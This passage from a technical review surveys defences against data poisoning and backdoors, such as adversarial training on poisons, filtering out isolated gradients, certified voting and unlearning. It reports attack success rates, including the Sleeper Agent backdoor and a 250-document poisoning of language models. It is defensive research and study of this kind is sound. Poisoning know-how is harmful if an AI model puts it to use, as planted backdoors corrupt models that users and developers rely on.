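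CutMix was more useful against a simple backdoor in which the attacker stamped a patch on every training image of one class. It reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the model could no longer recognise that class by the patch alone.

### Training on poisons made during the run

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the victim generates them throughout training and learns to classify them correctly. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted this method to poisoning. At each step, the victim randomly splits the batch into stand-in targets and images to poison. It then runs five updates of gradient matching to make poisons that would push the stand-in targets towards a wrong label, and trains on the whole batch with the correct labels.

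The victim can compute poisons for the model's exact current weights, whereas a real attacker has to guess the weights using a surrogate. This is why the victim needs only five updates, while the original attack uses 250.

With three-quarters of each batch poisoned, gradient matching's success fell from 90% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The attacker in this test knew the defence and trained the surrogate with it. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a true success rate of up to about 17% is plausible. Geiping and colleagues also let the attacker apply the defence while optimising the poisons, but this weakened the attack. Training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

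The same type of defence, using MetaPoison's two-step unrolling to make its own poisons, reduced MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%. The test used previously published MetaPoison poisons, so the attacker had not adapted to the defence.

The defence worked less well when the victim retrained only the last layer. It cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. Two filters stopped the attack completely with hardly any loss of accuracy, though the researchers gave the filters the number of poisons, which a real victim wouldn't know. Bullseye Polytope gathers its poisons around the target's features, which makes them easy to filter. With the other layers frozen, the victim can change little about how the model responds to the poisons.

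The victim also has to anticipate the form of the attack. To defend against backdoors, the researchers added patches to the training images instead of computing poisons. Patches of random noise reduced the success rate of a noise-like trigger from 70% to 30%, but reduced that of a small logo only from 80% to 66%. Patches cut from other training images, which amounts to CutMix, reduced both to about 26%.

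### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues found that most poisons contribute little. In a gradient matching attack with 500 poisons on a model trained from scratch, the smallest subset they found that still made the attack work contained about 40 images (8%). Few images can match the target's gradient when the perturbation must be small. During training, the gradients of those few move away from the gradients of other images in their class. They also stay far from one another because the poisons start from different images.

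The defence looks for such isolated gradients every few epochs. Within each class, it picks a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the other examples, and assigns every other example to its nearest representative. It then drops from training any representative with no other examples assigned to it. Suppose the gradients in a class were the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0, 2.1 and 7, and the victim picked three representatives. Two would come from the groups near 1 and 2. The third would be the example at 7, which would be dropped because no other example is assigned to it. In practice the method compares gradients with respect to the last layer's input, which take little computation.

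On the benchmark, this lowered gradient matching's success from 45% to 1% and accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. With fewer representatives, success was 2.3% and accuracy 92.5%. The defence also lowered the Sleeper Agent backdoor's success on patched images from 79% to 12%. Training took only slightly longer than usual, partly because fewer examples were left to train on.

Yang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attack but didn't run one. The attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together, and Yang and colleagues expect that finding them would take too much computation. They may be right, but Koh and colleagues got past nearest-neighbour filters by grouping poisons together, so this defence needs testing against an adaptive attack more than most do.

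Three of these papers tested gradient matching under very similar conditions, with a 1% budget, a bound of 16 and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Success, attacker unaware | Success, attacker adapts | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92% | All three |
| Clipping and weak noise | 77% | 86% | 91% | Borgnia and colleagues |
| Clipping and stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 82% | Borgnia and colleagues |
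| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 92% | Borgnia and colleagues |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87% | Borgnia and colleagues |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86% | Borgnia and colleagues |
| Training on poisons | 0% | 0% | 88% | Geiping and colleagues, Yang and colleagues |
| Dropping isolated examples, milder version | 10% | Not tested | 91% | Yang and colleagues |
| Dropping isolated examples, stronger version | 0% | Not tested | 89% | Yang and colleagues |

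Four-image mixup did about as well as MaxUp against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, but worse than MaxUp against one who did. Training on poisons did best against the informed attacker. That attacker adapted only by retraining the surrogate, though, and a more inventive attack might do better.

These rates are also averages over randomly chosen targets, and some targets are much easier to poison than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that a model's predictions throughout training indicate which CIFAR-10 images will be hard to poison, while a simpler measure of confidence does not. A victim could use these predictions to test a defence on the most vulnerable images. On TinyImageNet, however, they were too noisy to indicate difficulty consistently.

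### Adversarial training against availability attacks

Ordinary adversarial training works well against availability attacks that make small changes to the whole training set. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give a short argument for why it should. If the attacker moved an image from $x$ to $x'$ by at most $\epsilon$, then the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. The loss on the original therefore can't exceed the worst loss in that neighbourhood:

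$$L(x, y; \theta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x' + \delta, y; \theta)$$

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, averaged over the training set, so it also pushes down the loss on clean images that the victim never sees. In their main comparison, Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of poison, each with a bound of 8:

| Poisons | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
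|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Changes that lower a fixed model's loss | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Perturbations from a trained generator | 15.8% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training on the poisoned data reached about the same accuracy as adversarial training on clean data. Training with random noise instead helped a little against the random patterns and hardly at all otherwise. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 9 points if there is no attack, although a victim whose model performs no better than chance will know that something is wrong.

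The inequality holds whatever the attacker knows, but the victim has to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing the attacker's bound, and in the experiments a value that was too small left the model exposed. The inequality also guarantees little if the victim can't make its right-hand side small. An attacker might design poisons to keep it large, but the attacks in these tests weren't aimed at adversarial training.

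### Voting among models

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a given poison budget can change a prediction. In Levine and Feizi's (2021) method, the victim splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each training example belongs to only one part, so one poisoned example can corrupt at most one model.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "parrot", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other classes. At worst, each poison turns one vote for "parrot" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead by two. Seven poisons would leave "parrot" ahead by 23 to 21, and an eighth could produce a tie at 22. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any seven poisons. In general, if the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the vote withstands

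$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisons, where the brackets mean rounding down. This assumes that altering an example can't move it to a different part. If it can, one poison may affect two models, and the guarantee covers about half as many.

Because the calculation assumes that the attacker fully controls every corrupted model, an adaptive attack can't break the guarantee. But the defence needs many models. Certifying a prediction against the benchmark's 500 poisons takes a lead of 1,001 votes, so the victim needs at least 1,001 models, each trained on fewer than 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Certifying against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used against language models would take at least 501 language models.

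Voting may still help against more poisons than it certifies, since a real poison seldom controls a whole model. But this extra protection is not guaranteed, and only experiments can show how far it extends.

### Tracing poisons and unlearning them

If a victim notices a suspicious prediction, they can use influence functions to estimate which training examples caused it, or MAGIC to compute this more accurately. The most suspicious examples are those that most lower the loss on the wrong label. The victim can then remove them, but clean images may also rank highly, and people may never notice the error that a targeted attack causes.

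Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though certain examples had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) combines influence functions with unlearning and considers gradient matching among other attacks.

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is the ideal solution for privacy requests, where the data to remove are known exactly. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails when the victim of a poisoning attack has found only some of the poisons, because the rest put the backdoor back into the new model. Their method tries to remove the backdoor's effect using only the poisons found. It reduced the average loss of accuracy from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

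Unlearning may not repair a model even when the victim has found every poison. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, assuming that the victim has identified the poisons. Results varied considerably with the attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 examples with flipped labels, but not when removing 5,000. These tests covered flipped labels and backdoors, so they provide little evidence about unlearning clean-label poisons computed with gradients.

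An attacker can also target unlearning itself. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues on methods that update the model approximately and retrain it whenever the estimated error exceeds a limit. The attacker designs poisons that make this error large when the victim deletes them. The victim then has to retrain more often, which uses up much of the computation that unlearning was meant to save.

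The closest evidence for language models is that further training on clean text, a cruder repair, only slowly weakened the backdoor studied by Souly and colleagues.
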